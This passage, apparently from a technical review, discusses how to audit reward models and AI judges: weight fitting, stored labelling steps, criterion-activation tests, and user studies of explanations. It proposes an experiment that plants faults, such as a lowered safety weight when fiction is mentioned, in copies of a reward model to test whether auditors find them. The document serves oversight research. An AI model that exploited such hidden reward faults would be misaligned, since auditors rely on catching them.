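Some scores are below 50% because the benchmark over-represents pairs in which the worse response looks better, for instance by being longer or sounding more confident. ArmoRM scored 50.3%, no better than guessing. Newer language models may write better criteria than these four, but extra computation did not help the ones tested. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four sets of criteria and 46.8% when it sampled 32.

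In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in savings after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the response to ask for the rate. The generated criteria check the arithmetic, so the judge prefers a response that assumes 3%. A gated model with a fixed criterion called "correctness" could make the same mistake, and its weights would not show what went wrong.

Good criteria do not guarantee a sound verdict either. In another example, a human criterion required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one response lacked it, but still chose that response for its better explanation. In effect, the judge gave the requirement a low weight, but it did not report that weight as a number, which an auditor could read in a gated model.

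The written reasons can also be wrong when the verdict is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared model judges' critiques with human critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model with 44%. In one case, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution equally accurate and chose the first for its structure, while the human critic chose it because the second contained historical errors. These rates may be somewhat too high, because another language model judged whether the critiques matched, and a critique can differ from a person's without being wrong.

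### Auditing the judges

A reward model can break a written standard because the judges it learned from did. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 AI judges, each of which compared up to 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. It then fitted one weight per attribute to predict each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons. The method needs only a judge's answers, so an auditor could use it on a black-box reward model by getting the attribute comparisons from another source.

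The judges often agreed about the attributes but weighted them differently. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons, but on only 64% of those about factual accuracy. The average correlation between judges' weights was 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Each judge's weights changed little when the team refitted them on another half of the data.

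The fitted weights predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. Something other than fixed weights on these attributes must explain the rest. A gated model has an advantage here because its built-in weights account for all of its choices.

Cao and colleagues then fitted new weights to the datasets' own labels and left the attribute comparisons unchanged. Agreement with the labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5% to 72.0%. They also listed the six most important attributes in a judge's instructions. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised accuracy by three points, but the weights that best described the model's choices moved further from the target. A developer who wants particular weights should therefore set them directly.

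One set of weights per dataset is still crude. Wordier answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, and the same could happen between prompts within a dataset. Cao and colleagues suggest context-dependent weights as a next step, and a gate provides them.

### Auditing the labels

Labels are easier to audit if the labelling process stores its steps. In Lyu and Rahmani's system, a language model only answers simple questions about a prompt and a response, such as whether the topic is sensitive, whether the user wants instructions and whether the response refuses. Eight fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which response is better. Anyone with the stored answers can recompute all 465 preference labels without the language model.

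An auditor can change one stored answer and see whether the preferred response changes. For example, if a user asks about a sensitive topic for study purposes and doesn't request a method, the rules treat a refusal as unjustified and an informative response as helpful, so the informative response wins. If the stored answer to "asks for step-by-step instructions" changes from no to yes, the refusal becomes justified and the informative response harmful, so the refusal wins. A single misreading on this question can therefore reverse a training label, and the language model disagreed with people on it 43 times.

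In an earlier version, the language model read the prompt together with each response. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same prompt differently for the two responses. When it read the prompt alone, 65 of the 465 labels reversed. A policy trained on the new labels refused 40.8% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, three percentage points fewer than one trained on the old labels, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. The experiment supports letting a gate read only the prompt, since a response can distort how a model interprets the question, but it does not show which labels were right.

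### Testing whether a criterion matters in a context

An auditor also needs to know which criteria should count on which prompts. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* has a test for this, which it applies before building comparisons around a criterion. A language model scores 20 responses to a prompt from 1 to 10 on the criterion. In separate calls, it scores their overall quality without seeing the criterion. The test splits the responses at a criterion score of 7 and computes

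d = (average quality above 7 − average quality below 7) / typical spread within the two groups

Suppose that on one prompt, responses that cite sources average 7.5 for quality and the others average 6.5, with a typical spread of 1.0. The difference divided by the spread, d, is then 1, so citing sources counts as active on that prompt. The method keeps prompts with d between 0.5 and 2. On a request for a poem, d would probably be near zero.

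For each pair of responses, the method also divides the gap in criterion score by the larger of that gap and the gap in quality, and drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6. For example, a criterion gap of 2 and a quality gap of 5 give 0.4, so that pair is dropped. The ratio does not prove what caused a preference. If the criterion gap is 4 and the quality gap is 2, the ratio is 1, its maximum, even if better writing explains the whole difference in quality. Still, the checks helped in training. Removing them lowered the policy's score on an instruction-following test from 35.0 to 28.7.

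An auditor could compare d with each criterion's contribution in a gated model. A criterion that contributes a lot on prompts where d is near zero is worth examining, but the mismatch would not prove a fault, because d is only a correlation. Stronger language models may both cite more sources and write better, which would raise d even if the citations added nothing. The same language model also supplies both scores, so its biases can affect both.

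### Whether displayed weights help people

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people audit a reward model with and without access to its weights. Lyu and Rahmani also did not measure whether recorded steps help auditors find more errors. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of model.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 people tried to guess the predictions of text classifiers and to edit reviews to make the classifiers less confident. None of the explanations helped them guess, but seeing the coefficients of a logistic regression helped them lower its confidence. If this carries over to reward models, seeing the weights may help auditors more with edits and repairs than with predictions.

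*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested 124 people with no background in AI. Some saw which parts of the input influenced a game-playing agent, some saw its rewards, and others saw both or neither. Those who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. People who saw only the rewards had the most insight into subtler traits, such as the agent's "paranoia".

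People can also like an explanation that doesn't help them much. In *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024), participants rated explanations from a mixture-of-experts model above those from two other interpretable designs on four of five measures, including trustworthiness. Those ratings do not measure whether the explanations would have helped anyone find a fault.

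A direct experiment could start with one gated model and plant a different fault in each of several copies. One copy might reward length on medical questions, another might lower the safety weight whenever a user mentions fiction, and a third might swap the names of two criteria. Other copies would have no fault. Every auditor would get the same written standard, time and number of queries. One group would see only total scores, and a second would also see weights and contributions. A third would see plausible weights from an unrelated model, to test whether people trust any numbers they are given.

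The researchers would count the faults found and the false alarms, compare predictions with real scores, and test each repair on new prompts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first testing people without explanations. This would show which faults are so easy to find that seeing the weights makes no difference. If each auditor examined one copy, detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who find a fault would take about 90 people per group. The copy with swapped names would be especially informative, because auditors who see its weights might do worse than those who see only the scores.
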